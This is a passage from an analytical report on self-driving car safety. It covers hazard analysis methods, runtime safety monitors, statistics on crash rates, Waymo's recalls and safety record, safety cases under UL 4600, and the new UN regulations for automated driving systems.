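The researchers derived 59 potential triggering events from the limits of the sensors and software. Another 22 involved foreseeable misuse, including misunderstandings between the driver and the system. To find these, they treated the driver as a controller who could also give an unsafe command, such as switching the system off without noticing a vehicle nearby.

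Several entries resemble crashes described earlier.

| Potential triggering event in the study | Similar crash |
|---|---|
| The software deletes an object's track too early | Tempe, where Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions |
| The software mistakes a branching lane for a continuation of its own | Mountain View, where Autopilot steered into the paved triangle |
| The software tracks a truck's cab but not its trailer | The robotaxi that hit the rear half of an articulated bus |

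The first two crashes happened before the study, so the analysts may have known about them. The bus crash happened in 2023, three years after publication, which suggests that this type of analysis can identify failures in advance.

The researchers also listed 126 possible measures, many of which are closer to goals than solutions. One is that the camera should "operate in all weather conditions including rain, snow, fog, dust, sand, and smoke", but no ordinary camera can see through smoke that is thick enough. A more practical measure is that the radar should recognise when it cannot detect objects reliably and report this to the control unit. Many of the thresholds remain "TBD" because they depend on the vehicle.

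For a Level 3 system, Becker and colleagues suggest estimating how often a dangerous event goes uncorrected:

*P* = *P*<sub>1</sub> × [*P*<sub>2</sub> × *P*<sub>3</sub> + (1 − *P*<sub>2</sub>) × *P*<sub>4</sub>]

*P*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of meeting a triggering event that requires the driver to take over. *P*<sub>2</sub> is the chance that the system does not recognise the problem and gives no alert. *P*<sub>3</sub> is the chance that the driver fails to correct the problem without an alert, and *P*<sub>4</sub> is the chance that the driver fails to correct it with one.

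If *P*<sub>2</sub> is 0.1, *P*<sub>3</sub> is 0.9 and *P*<sub>4</sub> is 0.05, the system fails to recognise only a tenth of the problems, but these make up two thirds of the events that nobody corrects (0.09 out of 0.135). A developer could compare the total with a limit based on crash statistics, though the researchers say data for all four values are not readily available.

The study shows what analysts can find on paper. It involved no simulation or road testing, so it does not show whether a car designed around their findings would be safer.

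### From a missed detection to a crash

A developer that knows smoke can hide a pickup must still decide how many missed detections are acceptable. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) describes how errors over time lead to harm, and their MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) is a method for applying STEAM.

STEAM traces an error from one stage of the software to the next. In the smoke example, the perception stage does not detect the pickup for several seconds, the error passes through prediction and planning, and the car fails to brake.

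STEAM also separates the conditions of a scenario by their effects. Smoke affects what the sensors record. Road grip affects whether late braking ends in a crash, but not the camera image. The pickup changes the image and is also an obstacle the car could hit. Analysts can ignore the smoke while they calculate how much missed braking is dangerous, then include it when they look for causes of the missed braking.

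Czarnecki and Kuwajima use MoSAFE to work backward from a crash. In their example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. The car plans to brake gently at 1 m/s², but can brake at up to 8 m/s² if necessary. An error then interrupts the braking, and the car speeds up at 1 m/s² until the interruption ends.

| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Worst severity class |
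|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No crash | – |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 12 mph | S0 (no injuries) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 17 mph | S1 (light or moderate injuries) |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 23 mph | S2 (severe injuries) |
| 3.57 to 7.83 s | 34 mph | S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries) |

The timing of an interruption matters as well as its length. In one run, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s (13 mph), the same result as a single 2.39-second interruption at the worst moment. The table assumes the worst timing, so it may overstate the danger of a particular error but does not understate it within the model. By a calculation from the same figures, the shortest interruption that causes a crash, 1.97 seconds, begins when the car has already slowed to about 6 mph and is about 8 metres from the other vehicle.

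The analysts then trace the interruption back through planning and prediction to the patterns of perception errors that could cause it, and limit how often each pattern may occur. In the simplest case, each missed frame cancels the braking for 0.1 seconds, and nineteen or more missed frames during an approach of up to 150 frames could cause a crash. If the detector missed 5% of frames at random, that many misses would occur in about one approach in 5,000. In smoke, however, the misses would not be random, because smoke that hides the pickup in one frame is probably still there in the next.

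These limits apply to a car that starts braking early and has distance to spare. A car at 65 mph that first detects the pickup from 40 metres has no braking time to lose. Before adding errors, the method also checks that the specified behaviour is safe. This can expose a bad rule, but only in a situation that somebody has chosen to model.

### Checking for insufficiencies while the car drives

Developers can also try to catch undiscovered insufficiencies while the car is driving, using a monitor that checks the planner. A monitor that relies on the same perception software as the planner would miss the pickup too. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) surveys designs that add independent perception of the road.

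One of these designs has a separate perception system and switches to an emergency manoeuvre if the planned trajectory looks unsafe. It can detect objects that the main system misses, but a false alarm may stop the car in the fast lane of a highway. Another design lets the planner use only space that both perception systems consider free. This reduces unnecessary emergency stops but makes the car drive more cautiously.

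The researchers propose the Safety Shell, which runs several complete driving systems, called channels, side by side. Each channel has its own perception and planning and can continue the trip by itself. Typically every 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, the Shell compares each channel's trajectory with every channel's picture of the road. For each moment in the near future, it calculates the risk

*R* = Σ *P*<sub>E</sub> × *S*<sub>E</sub>

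where *P*<sub>E</sub> is the probability of a bad event, such as a collision, and *S*<sub>E</sub> is its severity. If the risk exceeds a set threshold according to any channel, the Shell treats the trajectory as dangerous from that moment.

The Shell normally uses a preferred channel, chosen for example because its driving is more comfortable. If that channel's trajectory becomes dangerous, the Shell can wait briefly for the channel to correct it before switching to a safe alternative. If no channel has a safe trajectory, the Shell starts an emergency manoeuvre at or near the last moment it could still work.

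In the smoke example, one channel might rely on lidar and miss the pickup while another detects it with radar. The Shell would determine that the first channel's trajectory hits an object detected by the second channel, and it could switch to the second channel, which would slow down or change lanes.

Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Shell with other designs in numerical simulations, and one comparison was between a three-channel version of the Shell and another three-channel design. They report that the Shell was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more of the time. These results are encouraging, but the researchers chose the scenarios and risk settings, and simulations cannot show how often real channels would make the same mistake.

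The channels need to differ enough that they do not all miss the same hazard. Even when their outputs differ, the Shell cannot determine for certain which one is right. The Shell also offers limited protection against specification errors. If none of the channels has a rule for a stopped school bus, they may all plan to drive past it. The risk calculation can include traffic violations, but only for rules that somebody has programmed.

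### Generating rare scenarios

Developers cannot wait for every rare scenario to occur on a test drive, so they also construct scenarios themselves. Becker and colleagues compiled 210 variables for this purpose, partly from the categories in the US database of fatal crashes. These include behaviour that a designer might overlook, such as a trailer swerving or a cyclist riding without lights.

| Type of variable | Number | Example |
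|---|---|---|
| Lasting feature of the wider road network | 31 | Type of road |
| Lasting local feature | 45 | Curve or bridge |
| Temporary condition of normal driving | 84 | Rain |
| Unusual event or condition | 50 | A driver who ignores a traffic signal |

The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. The 210 variables form 21,945 pairs and about 1.5 million groups of three. Many of these combinations are impossible, but each of the others may need tests at different speeds and distances.

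It is also unclear how specific a scenario should be. The 2019 version of the standard gives examples as general as road conditions that confuse radar and as specific as heavy woollen coats that affect ultrasonic sensors. An important case may be overlooked within a general entry, but a list of specific entries could be endless.

The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed combine road tests with analysis. A test drive might reveal a difficult combination of conditions, such as low sun on a wet bridge. Engineers can then add a known challenge, such as another car cutting in, and simulate many variations without having to encounter each one on the road.

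Language models could turn a crash report, or a sentence such as "a mattress falls from a van in a tunnel", into a draft scenario for a simulator. They might also suggest combinations that the team has missed. Engineers would still need to check that the scene is physically possible and falls within the ODD. A model's suggestion is also poor evidence of how often the scene occurs.

The simulator must also reproduce what the sensors would record. For the smoky highway, it has to model how smoke scatters laser pulses and headlight beams. Otherwise, the simulated car may detect a pickup that a real car would miss.

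### Can analysts list what they cannot imagine?

All these methods depend partly on people choosing which conditions, actions or events to examine, and people can choose only what they can imagine. Hanselaar and colleagues argue that analysis during development therefore cannot be guaranteed to cover every situation. They cite a study in which an improved pedestrian detector still missed a partly hidden pedestrian. Each rare situation adds little risk, but there are so many that together they add a great deal. Traffic may also change while a car is in service.

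The experts in NHTSA's study thought it unlikely that developers would ever find all the unknown hazardous scenarios, and they regarded how much testing is needed as an unresolved problem.

Developers do not have to anticipate every cause of a problem if they program the car to respond to the effect. For example, a car that drives slowly enough to stop within the distance at which it can detect a dark vehicle will slow down for smoke, dust, steam or blowing snow, even if its developers did not consider all of them. That distance is hard to measure, because sensors may give little indication of what they are missing.

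Other methods rely less on one analyst's imagination. Crash databases contain events that other people did not anticipate, and STPA's prompts can lead a team that had been thinking only about sensors to consider an unsafe stop. A Safety Shell can respond when channels disagree, even if nobody foresaw the cause. Each method still has gaps, so the objection is right that no search before release can be complete.

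But most of the earlier failures involved hazards that developers already knew about, such as jaywalkers, school buses, flood water and police officers directing traffic. The developers needed to examine these hazards more closely, for example by considering what a car should do when a truck hides the officer who told it to stop. The pickup towed backwards at an angle in Phoenix was different, because few analysts would have listed it.

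## Statistical evidence, safety cases and correction after release

Some hazards are discovered only after release, like the badly towed pickup in Phoenix. By then a fleet may have driven millions of miles without hurting anyone, but that record does not prove that few such hazards remain.

### What failure-free miles show

Suppose an event happens at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, and each event is independent of the others. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is e<sup>−*rn*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* miles with no event, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about

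*r* = 3/*n*

For example, 3 million miles without a crash rule out, at that level of confidence, a rate above one crash per million miles.

Deaths are so rare that showing a car is safer than human drivers takes a very long driving record. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US road death rate has stayed at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. To show that a car does better than 1.25, a company would need 240 million miles without a death, and to show that it does better than 1.1, more than 270 million. Even a car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 240 million miles without a death.

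By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety dashboard. We can't apply the formula directly to that total, because the dashboard groups crashes that cause death with those that cause serious injury, and its rates imply about three crashes in the combined category. The national death rate also includes freeways and rural highways, where the mix of crashes is different.

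The formula assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo's August 2025 software release caused its cars to start moving while beside stopped school buses, so miles driven before the release were poor evidence of how the cars would behave there afterwards. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, cites a 2016 paper, *Driving to safety*, for the view that we will need measures in addition to side-by-side comparisons of miles.

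### A situation met once in 10 million miles

If a car always mishandles a situation that it meets once in 10 million miles on average, the chance of meeting that situation in 1 million test miles is about 10%. The developer would need 30 million miles for a 95% chance.

A large fleet often meets the same situation. If the situation arises about once in 10 million miles, a fleet driving 6 million miles a week would meet it about every 12 days. Waymo's fleet seems to drive less. Waymo reported "over 4 million miles weekly" when its total was about 170 million miles. City totals on an earlier edition of its dashboard add up to 220.6 million miles through March 2026. Compared with the total through June, this means the fleet drove about 50.7 million miles from April through June, or 3.9 million a week. At that rate, it would meet the situation about every 18 days. The fleet may have grown since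 June.

A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet a situation that arises once every 10 million miles about once in 830 years. Most drivers will never meet it, and those who do will react differently from one another, whereas cars that share the same software will react alike.

Suppose one encounter in 20 injures somebody. The fleet would go almost a year between injuries, and the failure would add only 0.005 injury crashes per million miles. That is less than 1% of Waymo's overall rate of 0.67, so nobody could find the failure by watching the average, even though it happens in every encounter.

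### Waymo's crash rates and human drivers

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and four colleagues, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025) appears to be the latest full peer-reviewed comparison. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. The study is Waymo's own research, although the crash reports behind it are public.

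On its dashboard, Waymo applies the same methods to its newer miles. The figures below run to June 2026 and count every crash in which a Waymo car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
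| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rate as exact, although that rate is uncertain too. The injury benchmark, for example, assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police, a national estimate that may not fit every city. The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. According to Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, the same journal has accepted two newer Waymo studies that address time and location.

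In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared federal reports on driverless cars with state records of human crashes. They read each federal report from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Collision Repair Mag reports that this left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in almost 50 million miles, while human drivers had 900,509 crashes in about 222 billion miles. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. Chance variation in the 64 crashes alone gives a range of roughly 60% to 76% for that reduction, and the judgments about which crashes to count add further uncertainty.

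The two comparisons agree closely on injuries, where IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81%. They differ more in San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo's dashboard shows 90% fewer injury crashes. Both figures could be right because they measure different outcomes, but Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the IIHS figure may partly reflect inconsistencies in deciding what is police-reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one, but the comparison covers about 555,000 miles, so it is based on two or three crashes.

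*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types rather than crashes per mile. It finds that intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, which points in the same direction as Waymo's research. This method covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers. Only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

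Waymo's advantage over the average human driver on city streets is well supported. That average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA considers it far too low a standard. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers cannot calculate a crash rate for them.

The comparison's omissions matter more here. Both studies exclude freeways, so neither is evidence about closed freeway lanes. Illegally passing a school bus without touching anything does not count as a crash, and an empty car in flood water adds nothing to the injury figures. None of the Waymo recalls described earlier involved a reported injury, so all of those failures could have occurred without changing the company's published injury rates.

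### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, doubts that a company could find and fix such failures one at a time as its cars run into them. He argues that driving has a heavy tail, meaning a huge number of possible surprises, each very unlikely, which together carry too much risk to ignore.

His argument depends on how the surprises are distributed. Suppose a car meets one surprise per 100,000 miles, every kind is equally frequent and equally dangerous, and the developer repairs each kind perfectly after the first encounter. If there are *N* kinds and a car meets each at a rate of *p* per mile, the risk left after *n* miles is proportional to

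*N* × *p* × e<sup>−*pn*</sup>

Waymo's fleet drives about 200 million miles a year, which gives these results:

| Kinds of surprise | How often a car meets each kind | Risk left after 200 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once in 10 million miles | Almost none |
| 1,000 | Once in 100 million miles | 14% |
| 10,000 | Once in 1 billion miles | 82% |
| 100,000 | Once in 10 billion miles | 98% |

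The starting risk is the same in every row. In the last row, the developer makes about 1,980 perfect repairs in a year but removes only 2% of the risk. By contrast, a fleet of this size can easily find a situation that comes up once in 10 million miles.

Koopman adds that a situation can surprise a self-driving car even when everything in it is ordinary. A person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign looks like a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole. The car should stop and then go at the fixed sign, but stay stopped at the worker's sign until the worker turns it. Ordinary things can combine in so many ways that no training set will contain every combination.

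A commenter in the forum discussion *What's Hard About Long Tails?* objects that many failures may be possible but unlikely, and that developers could still build a superhuman driver by fixing problems one at a time. One repair, such as a sight-distance limit, can also cover many kinds of surprise, so the 100,000 kinds in the table might need far fewer repairs.

### Do the recalls fit the argument?

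New kinds of failure have kept appearing. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counted the school-bus recall of December 2025 as Waymo's fourth in two years, and at least four more followed in 2026. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that one of the early recalls concerned poles and similar fixed objects. Later recalls involved gates, school buses, floods, construction zones, closed lanes and police officers.

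The number of recalls is a poor measure of risk, though. Waymo was driving more miles in more cities, it had started using freeways, and regulators were watching it more closely. The company may also have become quicker to file recalls.

The injury figures are more informative. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that Kusano and colleagues found an 80% lower injury-crash rate over 7.1 million miles. Over 38 times as many miles, the reduction is 82%. Such a small change would be expected if each repair removed only a little risk, but it may also be that other drivers cause most of the remaining crashes. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. Repairs to Waymo's cars would not prevent most of these, because IIHS found that the cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than people did.

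The towed pickup is the best example of a heavy tail. School buses, roadworks and traffic police are common, and the cars mishandled the first two repeatedly within weeks. Those failures therefore belong near the top of the table, where repair after the first encounter should work well. Koopman would still call them edge cases, because he defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data. He even holds that any mistake without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition, which means no recall could count as evidence against his view.

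The school-bus violations and closed-lane entries also continued after Waymo changed its software. The heavy tail does not explain these repeated failures, because the problems were already known. They fit another of Koopman's points, that retraining on a known problem may not fix it. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behavior hard to remove, but he calls this speculation. Waymo described its school-bus remedy as changing the priority of two rules, so those violations may have a different cause.

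### How a safety case deals with unknowns

If miles alone cannot show that a car is safe, a developer needs a broader argument. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020 by the US standards organisation UL, calls for this argument to take the form of a safety case. The standard sets no mileage target or maximum crash rate. *ICSE keynote* (2022), the abstract of a talk by Koopman, traces UL 4600 to work at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center.

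A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe in Austin", into smaller ones that evidence can support or refute. An invented example for school buses might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car stays stopped while a school bus displays its stop signals |
| Argument | The software recognises the signals, waiting takes priority, and remote agents settle doubtful cases |
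| Evidence | Simulations, track tests and recordings from the road |
| Assumption | An agent can see the stop arm well enough to answer correctly |
| Safety performance indicator | Cars pass no more than 1 in 10,000 buses illegally |

The last row shows how UL 4600 deals with what developers do not know. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a limit that tests whether a claim or an assumption is still true. If cars exceed the limit, the claim or assumption is false, and the developer has to change the car, restrict it or revise the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

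Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to its faulty software. Under the limit in the example, these would have broken the claim unless its cars had met at least 120,000 stopped buses in that period. By the same formula, supporting the claim at the start would require 30,000 encounters without a violation.

The assumption about remote agents needs its own indicator. The operator could set a limit on the share of agents' answers that are wrong, and have a second person review a sample to check it. A mistaken "No" about a school bus would then count against the assumption even if the street was empty.

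Indicators like these cover only claims that somebody wrote down. Koopman and Widen criticise safety standards for concentrating on specific hazards that developers have identified, when cars in an open world can also meet hazards that nobody identified. Broader signals, such as hard braking, calls from the police or sudden requests for remote assistance, can help reveal these.

An operator can also estimate what share of future surprises will be of a new kind. I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised a method that bases this estimate on the kinds seen only once. If a fleet has logged 200 surprises and 60 were the only one of their kind, about 30% of the next surprises will probably be new kinds. If that share stays high as mileage grows, the developer cannot assume it has found most of the hazards. The estimate includes only surprises that somebody noticed.

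Companies write their own safety cases and have a commercial interest in the conclusions, so UL 4600 calls for independent assessment. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether its software is ready, but outsiders cannot see the complete case to check which indicators Waymo uses or what limits it sets for them.

### ISO/TS 5083 and the UN rules

In 2025 ISO published ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification, which has less authority than a full international standard. It gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and combines work on malfunctions, SOTIF and cybersecurity in one process. It deals more with the engineering that produces the evidence than UL 4600, which concentrates on what the finished argument must cover.

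UL and ISO documents bind a company only if it adopts them or a government requires them. The United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum went further on 24 June 2026 by adopting two regulations for ADSs, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a corresponding UN Regulation, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the car in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case. The manufacturer must also monitor the cars after release and report on them. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the Japanese co-chair of the working group said the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the regulation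 sets no single performance figure.

This approach suits unanticipated failures because a fixed test can include only the situations its designers chose. It also leaves much to the judgment of the authority that reads the safety case. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers which occurrences manufacturers must report after release. The US federal crash-reporting order is narrower in one respect, because it does not cover a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything.

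The UN rules do not yet govern robotaxis in American cities, because countries must first put a global technical regulation into their own law. Canada's carmakers support the rules, but Bennett Jones expects the country to update its standards only in the coming years. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but called them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

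### Four ways to correct a car after release

When monitoring reveals a failure, a company can change the software, narrow the ODD or rely on remote assistance. A regulator can also restrict the cars.

| Correction | Time taken in known cases | What it depends on | What a recurrence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software change | About 8 to 26 weeks | A correct diagnosis and a repair that also works in new places | The repair missed part of the problem, or there is another cause |
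| Narrower ODD | The same day, for the flood | Knowing where and when the hazard will occur | The operator's information was late or incomplete |
| Remote assistance | Seconds, if the car asks | A car that recognises its own doubt and a person who can see enough | The car did not ask, or the person was wrong |
| Regulator's restriction | 3 weeks for Cruise, 7 months for Waymo's freeway driving | Legal powers and prompt information | The restriction was too narrow, or the company broke it |

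#### Software changes

Only a software change can remove the cause of a failure and let the cars keep driving in the same places, but it is also the easiest correction to overrate. After Waymo told the Austin school district that it had fixed the software, the district recorded at least five more violations, according to BGR. The update may have helped, but it did not eliminate the failure.

A period without incidents is also weak evidence that a repair worked. By the 3/*n* formula, a gap three times as long as the previous average interval suggests the rate has fallen. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway zones on three dates in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, about once every 13 days, so roughly 38 days without another entry would have met this test. The cars returned to freeways on 25 June, and the events in the next freeway recall begin on 1 October, 98 days later. If nothing happened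 in between, the repair would have seemed successful for months.

The formula failed there because its assumptions did not hold. Waymo may have made few freeway trips at first, and its cars made the mistake in groups. A better test of a repair would count the closures that the cars handled correctly and include many different layouts.

#### Narrower ODDs

A restriction can work before anyone understands the cause of a failure. Waymo had introduced a new restriction to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars still entered them on 9 November, probably because the company's information about closures was late or incomplete. The recurrence is weak evidence about the driving software, which the restriction was not meant to improve.

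Waymo then withdrew from freeways completely. The withdrawal requires no information about cones and should prevent every failure of this type while it lasts. But it will not provide evidence that the cars have become better at recognising closures. Waymo would have to get that from simulation and from tests with a person behind the wheel.

#### Remote assistance

Koopman considers remote assistants essential to robotaxis, because people can apply common sense to situations missing from the training data. He argues that this is safe only if the car knows when to ask for help, the assistant understands the scene and has enough time and control to resolve the problem, and the company keeps human mistakes rare.

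Each condition has failed or could easily fail in the cases already described. In Phoenix, Waymo cars missed the ramp-closure signs, so nothing triggered a request for help. In Austin, the agent gave the wrong answer about the school bus. The Cruise car moved off again too soon for anyone to assess the scene.

Koopman suggests letting assistants review the events that led to a request, in case the car passed, for example, a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile earlier. He also warns that a car may be overconfident in the situations it was not trained for. Adding assistants would not solve this problem, because an overconfident car would not send them a request.

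#### Regulators' restrictions

A regulator's restriction has much the same effect on the road as a narrower ODD, but the company cannot lift it on its own. In June, Waymo decided for itself that its cars were ready to return to freeways. After the cars entered closed lanes again, California asked for evidence before letting them return.

The recurrence casts as much doubt on who judged the repair as on the repair itself. Waymo had the best data, but it also had the most to gain from resuming service. An outside authority has less reason to be optimistic, but it depends on the company for much of its information. That dependence can cause serious problems, as when Cruise failed to mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

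### Does a good average answer a repeatable failure?

Waymo's fleet injured far fewer people than human drivers would have, but its cars kept making the same mistakes around school buses and closed lanes. Those mistakes had not yet hurt anyone.

The case for relying on the average starts with Waymo's rate of injury crashes, which is 3.1 per million miles lower than the human benchmark. At 4 million miles a week, replacing every Waymo trip with an average human driver would mean about 12 more injury crashes each week. Stopping the fleet would add fewer crashes than that if some passengers took a bus or stayed at home, but it would probably still do much more harm than the school-bus failure. People outside the cars benefit too. Waymo's dashboard shows 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from the human benchmark.

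But Koopman and Widen argue in another paper that lower total risk is only one of several conditions for an acceptably safe car. A company must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people and must not let its cars drive negligently. A child getting off a school bus gains little from fewer airbag deployments elsewhere if robotaxis ignore the stop arm. A clean driving record doesn't entitle a human driver to pass a stopped school bus either.

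The lack of injuries also does not show that entering closed lanes is safe, because 11 entries without a collision are too small a sample. Koopman writes that "getting lucky doesn't scale", and a growing fleet will enter closed lanes more often even if its average rate stays the same.

Waymo says that its safety case, not its crash comparison, is meant to establish whether its cars are safe enough. This position is sensible, and it means the company cannot answer a complaint about school buses by citing its injury rates.

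The two sides conflict less when a correction would give up only some trips, as keeping robotaxis away from school buses at boarding times or off freeways would. A good average safety record is then a poor reason to refuse the correction. For freeways, there is no published average that could justify continuing to drive there.

Hand signals are a harder case, because no narrow restriction would keep the cars away from them. To rule out another collision like the one on 8 May 2026, Waymo would have had to stop its whole fleet until it finished the software update 26 weeks later. By Waymo's own figures, stopping the fleet might have led to about 320 more injury crashes if average human drivers had covered the same miles. The failure is known to have caused one collision in that period, with no reported injuries. In this case, the fleet's lower average rate of injury crashes is a good reason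 to keep the cars running while engineers work on the repair, but it doesn't justify taking half a year to finish it.
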